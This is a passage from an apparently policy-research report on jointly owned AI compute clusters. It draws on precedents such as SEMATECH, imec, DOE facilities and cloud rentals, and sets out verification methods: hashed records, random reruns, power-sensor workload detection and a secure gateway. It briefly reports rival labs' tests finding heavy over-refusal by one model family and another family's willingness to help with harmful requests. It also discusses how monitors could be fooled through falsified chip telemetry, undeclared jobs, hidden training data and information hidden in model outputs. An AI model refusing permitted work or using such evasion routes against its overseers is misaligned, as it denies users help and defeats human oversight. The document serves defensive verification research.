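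Few people would analyse the search for the Higgs boson in this way, because CERN has no customers who could switch to a competitor. A joint AI project might have such customers and would certainly have rivals. RAND proposes the tool for comparing organisations in general, but one can also use it to think about disclosure, which would affect the forces in different ways. If the project published a cheaper training method, it would help new firms enter the market and give existing rivals free research. If it released a good model openly, hospitals and small companies would have a substitute for the dominant firms' products and could bargain for lower prices.

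Secrecy is therefore the better policy if the members mainly want to earn money from the project, but openness may be better if they mainly want to stop depending on a few suppliers. Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* tries to combine the two aims. Participating companies and countries would be shareholders, who would get access to the project's data sets and research, plus a dividend from the models it sells. Outsiders would have less access than members, as at ITER. The arrangement might also weaken the members' commitment to openness, because publishing a method could reduce their dividend.

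### The EU's plans and the name

In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. The EU was then starting its AI Factories, which give start-ups and academics access to computing. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, the EU capped investment in computing at €400 million for each factory, enough for about 5,000 GB200 superchips. They thought this was far too little for frontier models, and that the factories' governance was unsuited to more capable and autonomous systems.

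As of November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues expected five larger sites, called "gigafactories", by 2027, with more than 100,000 AI chips each. Each would be about the size of the cluster that A, B and C share. If several companies used one of these sites, they could not tell from the number of chips who could inspect whose work.

Critics object to calling such plans a CERN. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* notes that twelve countries founded CERN with a binding treaty to ensure that they worked together, and concludes that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of this. The difference matters for openness because CERN's duty to publish is part of its treaty, so a new director cannot drop it.

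Petropoulos and colleagues reply, in effect, that Europe cannot wait for a treaty. They recommend a joint undertaking, a type of public-private body that the EU can create under its existing treaties. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs the EU's supercomputers, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. This is a fair answer on speed, and the EU could write a duty to publish into the new body's founding regulation. But Petropoulos and colleagues do not include this duty in their list of seven legal requirements for the body, which includes freedom to hire, commercial applications and public control.

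### Should inspection come first?

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the more basic objection that political agreement should come before the technical work. For example, governments first agreed in the Vienna Convention to protect the ozone layer, then adopted controls in the Montreal Protocol and tightened them as experts reviewed the evidence. The essay calls for an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It also expresses doubt that the leading AI companies would join one project, though it would support a credible plan that combined joint development with a pause.

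The order matters for co-owners of a cluster because their bargaining power changes. Before C pays its share, it can refuse to join unless A and B accept inspection. Once the chips are running and A has customers who depend on them, C will find it much harder to insist on inspection.

Brundage would do more of the technical work first. He argues that better security features on chips would make new agreements possible, since a seller today must often either trust a buyer's written promise or not sell. He also sees a need for tools that let sceptical outsiders verify an AI system's safety without weakening its security.

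The ozone comparison supports him to some extent. Governments could control the harmful chemicals largely by counting how much factories produced, much as an operator counts chip-hours. But counting chip-hours does not show what A did with its chips, so a promise to allow inspection would be worth little until somebody could carry out the inspection. Before it pays, C could still demand the right to inspect and leave the methods to be improved later.

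### What each design would reveal

The table lists rented computing and separate chips as designs of their own, because in both cases each user runs its own jobs. "Not stated" means the proposal sets no rule.

| Design | What it would publish | What members would share | What co-owners would see of workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| European institute, lower tier | Open research and low-risk models; parts of its strategic audits | Research, including with partial members and partner companies | Quarterly reports and strategic audits; no rule for individual jobs |
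| European institute, upper tier | Safety assessments and models' capabilities, but not dangerous weights | Sensitive research, with full members that meet cybersecurity thresholds | Quarterly reports and strategic audits; no rule for individual jobs |
| European institute, computing rented to companies | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Companies with separate chips at one secure site | Not stated | Power supply and physical security | Not stated |
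| Merged frontier project | Some scientific results and possibly weaker models; commercial rights undecided | Chips, staff and algorithmic secrets, perhaps in compartments | Clear rules on who may know what, but no specific right to inspect jobs |
| Partnership of middle powers | For the founders to decide | Jointly developed intellectual property, including industrial secrets | Not stated |

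## How do competitors that share a facility protect their secrets?

Proposals for joint AI projects mostly don't specify what members would see of one another's jobs. Organisations that already share expensive equipment have had to decide this, because a rival may use the same machine the next day. Their contracts show what users reveal in practice and to whom.

### Publish the results or pay for the machine

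The US Department of Energy owns supercomputers, X-ray sources and other equipment that outside scientists and companies may use under either of two standard contracts. SLAC's *DOE Non-Proprietary User Agreement Required to Access National User Facilities* (2022) describes the terms at two X-ray facilities in California, where users pay nothing under the non-proprietary agreement and the full cost of their use under the proprietary one. Data from non-proprietary research become public, according to the Department of Energy's *Access to High Technology User Facilities at DOE National Laboratories*.

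Under the *User Agreements* of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, a non-proprietary user may bring proprietary data or software, but must intend to publish and must not need protection for any of the output. A carmaker could therefore test an unpublished engine design there, as long as it was willing to release the results.

An AI company would find that line awkward. Suppose partner A trained A-7, its programming assistant, on these terms. A could keep the training text private because it is an input, but would have to give away the finished weights, which are an output and also the product. A would presumably choose the proprietary contract, for which Oak Ridge requires payment in advance.

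Paying users still disclose some information about their work. NERSC, a Department of Energy supercomputer centre in Berkeley, California, treats the title and scope of a customer's work as public information under its *Proprietary User Agreement*. The customer and the centre must also agree on a "meaningful list" of results and data to release.

Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Open Data User Agreement Sample* requires the user to give a functional description of the work, which the operator needs to run the facility. The description must leave out anything proprietary. The director must then approve the research. The Molecular Foundry, a nanoscience centre in Berkeley, puts proposals for proprietary work through peer review. The customer then does all the research. The Foundry's staff may give technical help but do not generate or review the data.

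If A trained A-7 under rules like these, B and C might read a title such as "Training a language model to repair software". They would learn the type of job and its stated purpose, which is level 2 and a small part of level 3. The operator would also know A's hours, because it has to bill for them. But A would write the title and the description, and nobody at the laboratory would check them against the files. Under the same title, A could run a second job that trained a model to break into computer networks.

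The public owner of a facility sometimes pays for research whose results a company may keep secret. Under NERSC's *ALCC Proprietary User Agreement*, a government programme covers some or all of the cost for selected industrial users.

### Europe's shared supercomputers

The EuroHPC machines are closer to a jointly owned cluster, since the EU and many of its governments pay for them together. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, any European organisation, including a company, can apply for free computing time for open science if it makes the results openly available. EuroHPC JU (2025) invited proposals for "industry open R&D" alongside academic research.

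Companies that want privacy need another way to get access. Slides published by ENCCS (2021), a Swedish supercomputing centre, describe a plan to reserve up to 20 per cent of the machines' capacity for paying commercial customers, who would skip the open calls and peer review. These customers would have to come from eligible countries and use the machines only for civilian purposes. The European Commission also planned for companies' worries about secrecy. Its draft law, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569* (2020), defines an "industrial-grade" supercomputer partly by its stricter requirements for security and confidentiality.

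The civilian rule is unusual among these terms because it restricts what a customer does with the machine. To enforce it, the operator would have to know the purpose of each job, which a bill for processor hours does not show. A customer could declare a study of the airflow around a passenger aircraft but simulate a missile instead. Both jobs might use the same software for about the same number of hours, and neither would have gone through peer review.

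EuroHPC has since added a separate track for industry at its AI Factories. The ADR Association (2025), a European industry group, puts the track's share at up to 30 per cent and says a special group selects the large projects. Bayern Innovativ, Bavaria's innovation agency, describes a "fast lane" for projects of up to 50,000 chip-hours, whose applicants must show that they need the capacity. Small firms and start-ups pay nothing.

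A-7 took 14.4 million chip-hours, 288 times the limit of the fast lane. Nobody could use that lane to train a frontier model from scratch, so EuroHPC runs little risk by asking its users few questions. The co-owners of a cluster could likewise ask for less information about small jobs, although a small job that runs an existing model might still be dangerous.

### SEMATECH and the recipes its members kept

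Unlike most users of a public supercomputer, who work on unrelated problems, the founders of the research consortium SEMATECH sold similar products in the same markets. US chip makers, including Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and IBM, set it up in August 1987 because they were losing ground to Japanese companies. It soon had 14 members. The Department of Defense paid about half of the consortium's budget of roughly $200 million a year. Members sent engineers to a shared plant in Austin, Texas, typically for two years, and the engineers took what they learned back to their employers.

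The members had planned to develop new manufacturing processes together. Making a chip takes more than a hundred steps, and companies often find the right settings by experiment. A rival can buy the finished chip without learning those settings, much as B could copy A-7's weights without learning how A trained the model cheaply.

In its second year, SEMATECH shifted from this plan to prioritizing projects with the industry's suppliers of machines and materials. According to Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998) in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, the main reason was that members were reluctant to share process technologies critical to their success in the market.

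Government auditors who followed SEMATECH at the time gave other reasons. According to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), the consortium cut back its first manufacturing project because it lacked the resources for everything it had planned, wanted to move on to the next generation of chips, and thought some tasks would not benefit its members. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) traces the wider change to an internal study, which found that members planned to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their advanced plants from US suppliers, so little that the suppliers might not survive. *SEMATECH and collaborative research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) adds that the original aims proved hard to achieve.

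These explanations are compatible, because work on suppliers' machines helped the suppliers without requiring Intel to show AMD its recipes. But the evidence that secrecy was the main cause is weaker than it looks. Ham and colleagues wrote almost a decade later, although they had spoken to SEMATECH's chairman and others in the industry. GAO got much of its information from SEMATECH's own officials, who had little reason to tell Congress that the members distrusted one another. Two members had also supplied manufacturing technology for the first phase, so they were willing to share some of their technology. Secrecy probably contributed to the change, but nobody has shown that it would have been enough by itself.

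Projects with equipment makers took about $130 million of SEMATECH's $233 million budget in 1991, up from less than $30 million two years earlier, according to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996). LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left the consortium in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had given up process research in favour of grants to equipment companies. So at least these three members still wanted the joint work that the others had supposedly been too secretive to do. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that critics called the change a failure, but many executives thought SEMATECH was now on the right track.

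The new programme created its own secrecy problem, because suppliers competed with one another too and feared that their designs would leak. According to Ham and colleagues, SEMATECH responded by moving most equipment projects from the shared plant to the suppliers' own sites, and suppliers generally owned any resulting intellectual property. Partners A and B could protect themselves in a similar way by each working on a private block of chips, but C would learn least about their work under that arrangement.

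GAO found that when the members' engineers compared problems, they often discovered that they had been guarding similar trade secrets, so some of those secrets were worth less than the members had thought. *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors* describes the same change across the industry. Before the mid-1980s, most makers of silicon chips assumed that more than half of what they knew was proprietary. From the late 1980s, most found that they could share more than half. These proportions are rough impressions, since nobody can count knowledge this way. A and B may well have discovered some of the same training methods independently, but they could only find out by comparing notes or letting someone else compare for them.

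According to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited*, once the programme had settled down, members funded common projects that would help the whole industry and competed through internal research that they tried to shield from one another. A member's engineers in Austin could therefore examine the joint work in detail, which is roughly level 4. Membership did not let them see what a rival was doing in its own plants, even at level 1.

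Members also had a financial reason to share. Irwin and Klenow estimate that SEMATECH reduced its members' combined research spending by about $300 million a year, which they attribute to less duplicated work. Flamm and Wang consider the result only marginally significant and the interpretation too confident. A partner in an AI cluster could not expect a similar saving from inspection, because letting C check A's job for misuse would not make A's next model cheaper to train.

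SEMATECH later admitted foreign rivals to a project on larger silicon wafers, which was expected to cost the industry more than $10 billion. Thirteen companies from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan joined, including Samsung and TSMC. They and a parallel group in Japan agreed to reduce the number of accepted systems for carrying wafers around a factory from ten to two. They could do this without disclosing secrets because a standard carrier reveals nothing about how a company makes its chips.

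### Joint and private results at imec

imec, a research institute in Leuven, Belgium, has built a similar division into its contracts with chip companies. Competing firms send engineers to work with imec's staff in its clean rooms on problems that all of them expect to face. imec and the participating company share ownership of general results to which the company's engineers contribute, and each can use them freely. A company can also pay for separate work on its own products, and it alone owns those results.

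ITER separates what suppliers knew beforehand from what they invent for the project. At imec, the division depends on how close the work is to a product that one company will sell. For example, several companies might study how a new light-sensitive coating behaves on a wafer, and one of them could then pay imec to adapt the coating to its next processor. The others would learn about the coating but not about the processor. If AI companies divided their work the same way, they could share research on, say, faulty chips with little privacy problem, but almost every training run of a commercial model would stay private.

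### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's work

Microsoft has gained much deeper access to the technology of a competitor, OpenAI. It sells competing AI products and supplies OpenAI with much of its computing. It also has a 27 per cent stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including the models' architecture and weights, until 2032. According to Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, Microsoft's rights to "research IP", the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, would end in 2030, or sooner if a panel verified that OpenAI had achieved AGI. He found the boundary between research IP and OpenAI's other IP unclear.

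In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI still described the licence as exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). In April they made it non-exclusive, though it still runs to 2032, and OpenAI can now serve its products through any cloud provider (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's announcement covers models and products but not research methods, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the earlier terms for those methods still apply.

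Weights, architecture and confidential methods are all level 4 material, so Microsoft's licence shows that an AI company will reveal its most valuable secrets to a competitor if it gets enough in return. Microsoft provided money and computing on a scale that few others could offer. B would have to make A a very attractive offer to get the same access.

Even so, the two have reportedly quarrelled over what the agreement required OpenAI to hand over. In March 2025, The Information reported that Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's consumer AI business, had complained that OpenAI was not documenting how its o1 model reasoned before it answered. In June 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported a dispute over OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf, which makes AI programming tools. OpenAI did not want Microsoft, which sells a competing tool, to obtain Windsurf's technology through the licence. OpenAI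 never completed the purchase.

Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they describe problems that a cluster's partners could easily have. A could hand over all of A-7's files and still leave out the explanation an inspector would need to understand them. If the partners had a right to see everything A owned, A might keep its most sensitive projects away from the shared cluster.

The licence lets Microsoft use OpenAI's technology in its own products, but it does not give Microsoft a right to follow OpenAI's daily work. Microsoft could run a model for years without learning what OpenAI's staff do with their own copy. As OpenAI moves more of its work to other clouds, Microsoft will be able to count a smaller share of OpenAI's computing.

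### Renting from a rival

Other frontier developers rent chips from competitors. Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude, agreed in October 2025 to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its AI chips. Anthropic also uses SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, although SpaceXAI sells a rival chatbot.

To bill a tenant, a landlord has to know how many chips it has rented out and for how long, so it has level 1 information about a competitor. It can also measure how much electricity the chips draw and how much data enters and leaves the building, and might guess from these whether the tenant is training a model. When a tenant signs up for twice as many chips as before, the landlord gets an early hint of its plans.

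The tenant mainly wants to stop the landlord from learning more. Cloud contracts normally limit how the provider can use customers' data, and customers encrypt much of what they store. Providers also forbid illegal uses, but a provider that searched its competitors' jobs for violations would soon lose them as customers. Commercial landlords therefore have good reason to look at as little as possible.

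Cloud providers learn much more about their customers than they reveal about themselves. Google can count the chips Anthropic rents, but Anthropic can't see how many chips Google uses to train Gemini. In the cluster owned by A, B and C, each partner would want to watch the others as closely as they watched it. The operator would therefore have to give all three the same records, including records of any computing the operator itself used.

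### Testing a rival's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on models that the other had already released, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The testers sent the models questions and tasks through the interfaces that ordinary software developers use. To allow the tests, each company switched off some of the external safeguards on its own models.

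Both companies reported unflattering results, which suggests that neither was merely being polite. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one set of tests for false statements. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than it expected to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as planning attacks. It also judged that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models on most of its tests.

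Each company therefore let a direct competitor look for faults in its products and publish the results. On a shared cluster, this would be part of level 3, because the testers learned about the models' behaviour and abilities. They did not get the weights or the training data, so they could have missed a hidden instruction. Both companies tested models already on sale, so they learned nothing about models that the other was still developing or using only internally.

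On 1 August, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude after accusing its staff of breaking the terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations and performance comparisons. The two companies could evidently maintain limited access for safety work during a commercial dispute, which is encouraging for A and B. But Anthropic could also decide which uses counted as safety work. If A had the same freedom, it could shut B out just when B became suspicious.

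The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives its members a more regular way to share information. In March 2025 it announced that its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, had signed an information-sharing agreement covering weaknesses in their models and ways to exploit them, threats from outsiders, and capabilities that might endanger the public. If A discovered a prompt that disabled a model's safeguards, it could warn B before criminals used the same prompt on B's model.

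Such a warning helps the company that receives it and does the sender little harm. It may also be easier to defend under competition law than an exchange of product plans. But the warnings mostly concern attacks by outsiders. Each member chooses what to report, so a company that was misusing its own model would be very unlikely to report it through the Forum.

### Why these arrangements don't look for a partner's misuse

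The table compares what other users or competitors learn in each case. The levels are approximate because nobody designed these arrangements to fit them.

| Arrangement | What others learn | What they do not learn | Level of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid private use of a US public facility | Title, scope and an agreed list of results | The remaining data and results | 2, and a stated purpose |
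| Open science on EuroHPC | The published results | Working files the user does not publish | Part of 3, after the work is done |
| SEMATECH and imec | Joint research | Members' private research | 4 for joint work, none for private work |
| Microsoft's licence from OpenAI | Licensed models and products, including weights | What OpenAI's staff use the models for | 4 for the technology, little for its use |
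| Computing rented from a rival | The landlord learns the number of chips and hours | What the job is for, and its contents | 1 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests | How released models behave | Weights, training data and unreleased models | Part of 3 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Selected warnings about threats and models | Everything a member chooses not to report | None for individual jobs |

Microsoft's licence and the cross-tests are the best evidence that rivals can accept transparency, because in both cases a company let a competitor see something that could hurt the company's own interests. SEMATECH's members accepted transparency for joint work but protected the research that gave them an advantage. Tenants of rival data centres try to avoid transparency altogether.

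All these arrangements were designed to address concerns other than misuse. Public laboratories want taxpayer-funded research to reach the public, or else they want the user to pay. SEMATECH's members feared that others would benefit without contributing, so at first they delayed non-members' access to new equipment by a year. Microsoft wanted technology to sell. Where the parties worried about one another, they mostly feared leaks, so they limited what each could see, whereas detecting misuse requires seeing more.

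The stakes were also lower. If a SEMATECH member had secretly used the Austin plant for its own product, the others would have lost some money and machine time. They could have complained to the board, or left after giving two years' notice. An X-ray facility faces a similar loss if a customer lies about a sample. Harm on that scale would rarely justify having an inspector read every user's files.

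C could not protect itself by leaving. If it gave notice because it suspected A of preparing a cyber attack with a model trained on the cluster, A would keep the model and its own chips. C would lose its vote and its access to the operator's records when it needed them most.

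## Can a workload be checked without exposing its secrets?

A partner could reveal much less than those companies did if a machine checked the partner's description of a job against its files and showed people only whether the description was true. Researchers have built and tested parts of such a system, but Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

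A checker must confirm that the jobs a partner declares are what the partner says they are, and that the partner ran no others. Rerunning jobs helps to check the declared work. To find undeclared work, the checker needs sensors, counts of chip-hours or a record of network traffic.

### From a fingerprint to a verdict

Suppose a customer asks A-7, the programming assistant that partner A trained in June, to repair a program. A saves the request, A-7's answer, the model version, and the chip and software settings. This is all level 4 material, so A keeps it on its own storage.

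A then computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the record and immediately gives it to the checker. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any length, and changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody can work out the record from the hash, and A cannot later find a different record with the same hash. This commits A to one version of events without revealing it, but that version may still be false, so the checker has to test it.

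The record must also be long enough that nobody can guess it. Language models pick tokens from a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, point out that if A hashed each token separately, a checker could hash the entire vocabulary and look for matches. They recommend hashing at least ten tokens together, or grouping many messages under one hash.

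Later, the checker picks some hashes at random and A sends the matching records to a secure facility that both sides trust. Computers there hash each record to confirm that it is the one A committed to. They then rerun the job and compare the result with the one A recorded. If the two agree, the facility reports a pass.

Only that verdict leaves the building. Baker and colleagues describe small clusters that let a lot of information in and very little out, with physical security that both sides can confirm. The verdicts on 3,200 records would fill 400 bytes, about as much as a few sentences of text. A large model's weights can fill a terabyte, 2.5 billion times as much, so nobody could smuggle them out in the verdicts.

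### How many records to check

The checker can rerun a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* randomly chosen records are all true with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 checks will find at least one with 96 per cent probability. This probability hardly depends on the total number of records, so a large cluster needs about as many checks as a small one.

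Each record should cover the same amount of computing, or a huge training job might count for no more than a short chat. If each covers one chip-hour, the 100,000-chip cluster that A, B and C own could produce up to 72 million records in June.

| Share of June's computing misreported | Equivalent use | Random checks for a 95% chance of catching it | Chips needed to do the reruns in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
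| 1% | 1,000 chips all month | about 300 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.1% | 100 chips all month | about 3,000 | 4 |
| 0.01% | 10 chips all month | about 30,000 | 42 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 chip for three days | about 3 million | about 4,200 |

In the first row, a partner misreports 720,000 chip-hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, that is about 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 5 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. A checker could probably detect the misreporting with a few hundred reruns.

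Small-scale misuse is much harder to catch. In the last row, the partner misreports only 72 chip-hours. But at 2,000 tokens a second, the rate Cankaya and colleagues assume, a chip could produce about 500 million tokens in that time, which might be plenty for a cyber attack. To have a good chance of catching such misuse, the partners would have to set aside about 4 per cent of their computing capacity for reruns.

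The formula also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false record, and that the partner made a record in the first place.

### Can a job be rerun exactly?

A checker can learn something from a mismatch between two runs of a job only if the job, run as declared, gives the same result each time. AI jobs often don't, because chips round numbers as they calculate, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 101.

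An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order in which it adds them can slightly change the result. That order depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together). In one experiment in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), only 16 of 20 repeated runs gave the same tokens as the first run on the same input. A checker who required an exact match would have suspected an honest user in the other four.

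Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found a way around this for inference. In tests, ordinary software on Nvidia chips gave bit-for-bit identical results when the chip type, weights, software, batch size and division of the model across chips stayed the same. The exceptions were a few models whose compressed weights needed a particular kind of software. Of the things that must stay the same, only the batch size changes constantly, and A can record it as one extra number at each step without slowing the job down.

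The facility might not need AI chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, and in one part of a small model it correctly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values. Cankaya estimates that three server processors could handle the basic arithmetic for 3,200 typical checks a day, though imitating the rounding would require at least ten times as many processors. A would not have to store all the intermediate values, because a hash of one value near the end works as a fingerprint of everything that led to it.

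So far this works only for inference on Nvidia chips. Cankaya expects the imitation program to extend to mixture-of-experts models, the design of most frontier models, but has not yet built that version. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list of what a user should record, including the other requests in the batch and the state of the random number generator. According to the paper, even a complete record does not guarantee an exact match, but it makes mismatches easier to explain.

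Developers can also use software that gives the same answer whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early version from Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, produced about 61.5 per cent fewer tokens per second, though Cankaya puts the loss at about 20 per cent. Newer software is much faster. The method in *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) needed only 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, while the exact modes already built into the same software needed 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

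A might adopt such software even if nobody inspected its work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer's report on its own model, says that exact repetition in training and inference helps find faults, and claims that it slows the work only slightly. Xin and colleagues found that one kind of training stayed stable with exact repetition but collapsed on standard software.

Training is harder to rerun than inference. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and published all the training data and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat a step on a single machine, even one with a different make of chip, and get exactly the same result. The method takes about five times as much compute as well-optimised ordinary training. If A-7's compute had risen by the same factor, A would have needed 72 million chip-hours, the cluster's entire capacity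 for June. Part of the extra compute goes to getting identical results on different makes of hardware. A facility with the same chips as the cluster could avoid that part, and DeepSeek's approach, which takes less compute, might then be enough.

Random checks are also a poor way to look for a hidden instruction in a model because, as Donaghy and colleagues note, somebody could insert one with only a few training examples. Open-1B's training took roughly 85,000 steps, so if a single step had used undeclared data, 3,200 random checks would have had less than a 4 per cent chance of including it. Donaghy and colleagues propose that many auditors each repeat some of the steps until they have covered the whole run. For A-7 this would require at least another 14.4 million chip-hours. Repeating the whole run would only prove that A used the data it declared, and somebody would still have to search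 those data for the instruction.

### An account of every chip-hour

Undeclared jobs show up in compute accounting as a gap between the chip-hours measured and the chip-hours declared. The table breaks down the June account, in which the operator measured 4 million more chip-hours than the partners declared.

| Entry | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity of 100,000 chips over 30 days | 72 |
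| Idle or under repair, as measured by the operator | 8 |
| In use, as measured by the operator | 64 |
| Declared by the partners and supported by random reruns | 60 |
| Unexplained | 4 |

Four million chip-hours would be enough for about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than a quarter of the estimated training compute for GPT-4. The partners would first look for an innocent explanation. Suppose B finds records of failed jobs it forgot to declare, and reruns confirm that they account for 3.6 million of the missing hours. The remaining 400,000 would be enough to run about 560 chips all month. The partners should agree in advance how large a gap they will tolerate, because otherwise they will argue about it when one of them is already under suspicion.

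Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that with most methods it is difficult to prove that the unverified hours are too few for a violation. One reason is that the same job can take very different amounts of time even when nobody is cheating. On six servers, Open-1B's special software reached about 5 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed, while ordinary software for the same model reached about 27 per cent. A checker who knew only the model's size could not tell which to expect. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's efficiency and power use as an unsolved problem. Timing a sample of the job on the same type of chip would help.

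### Telling training from inference without reading files

Sensors outside a chip can provide evidence about the type of job it is running. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a probe to measure the electricity flowing into one Nvidia H200 chip. The researchers took 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The probe works without the chip user's cooperation.

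*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that the chips already produce, so it needs no added probes. Its data come from 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised as something else, and from 59 jobs of other kinds. But according to the study of electric current, somebody could falsify readings from the chip itself. On a jointly owned cluster, the operator would therefore have to prevent the partner using a chip from tampering with its readings.

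In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took a different approach, in which software learned only what permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. On one H200 GPU, the software detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

This method is only as reliable as the recording of permitted work. If the recording omits a permitted type of job, the monitor may raise false alarms almost constantly, which the partners will notice. If the recording includes forbidden work by mistake, the monitor may later miss such work without warning. The partners would therefore need to supervise the recording closely and regularly test the monitor with jobs they know to be training.

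False alarms could be a serious problem on a large cluster. At Kimpson's rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. That rate is based on a single false alarm, so it isn't reliable. The operator could also give less weight to an alarm on one chip when its neighbours seemed normal. But Kimpson tested a very small model on one chip, so the results may not apply to thousands of chips training a large model together.

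The two types of job also differ in their network traffic. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, whereas a group that only answers questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and connections to the outside that can carry text but are too slow for training updates. This would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to A's code, though inspectors would have to monitor the equipment. Partner A could run its customer service on such groups and train A-7 elsewhere, but it could no longer switch chips from one task to the other overnight.

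### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

Cankaya and colleagues propose recording a cluster's traffic without letting the checker read it. All the cluster's connections to the outside would pass through a "Secure Gateway Device". In their main example, the device sits just behind the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic, before that traffic reaches individual machines. Outgoing traffic takes the same route in reverse.

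The device first removes ways to hide a message. Each packet of data carries labels that the sender can partly choose, so the device replaces these with random numbers. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. It then hashes the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the checker.

A keeps a readable copy of its traffic. When the checker challenges a hash, A sends the matching traffic to the secure facility for a rerun. A cannot leave out a message it wants to hide, because it does not write the list of hashes.

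The device doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. A might fear that the checker's processor is secretly sending out more than hashes, so an optical splitter, which divides a beam of light and contains no software, gives A a copy of everything that goes to the checker. A can then recalculate the hashes itself. A also controls when the hashes leave, so the checker's processor cannot send signals through their timing. The checker uses another splitter to check that A's equipment has not changed the hashes.

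To generate the random numbers, each side commits to a number with a hash. Both then reveal their numbers and the device combines them, so neither side can choose the result. Cankaya and colleagues avoid shared processors because it is hard to prove to a rival that a chip contains no hidden flaw.

They estimate that the owner of a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips answering customers at full speed would, in the worst case, store about 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The disks would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The checker would store 200 petabytes of hashes, or 2 petabytes if each hash covered 100 packets.

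The design does not cover the reruns or whether a job is acceptable. It also assumes somebody else guards the building against secret connections and looks for undeclared clusters. It stops a partner from getting a secret job's results out unrecorded, but not from running the job. The largest remaining gap is that a model's answers could carry hidden information, and closing it depends largely on exact reruns.

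The device is still a concept. Banks, stock exchanges and armed forces already use some of the components, but a simulation of the device handled only about 39 megabits a second, while a single connection at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100,000. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. On the cluster of A, B and C, one device at the edge of the building would handle all the partners' traffic together, so each partner's block of chips would probably need its own device.

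### Secure chips and mathematical proofs

Confidential computing could move some of the checking from a separate facility into the chips. Suppose C wants to test A-7 for hacking skill. A and C first inspect the program that will run the test. A then sends the encrypted weights and C sends the encrypted questions. The chip decrypts both in a protected area, runs only the agreed program, and signs the result. C learns the score without seeing the weights, and A doesn't see the questions.

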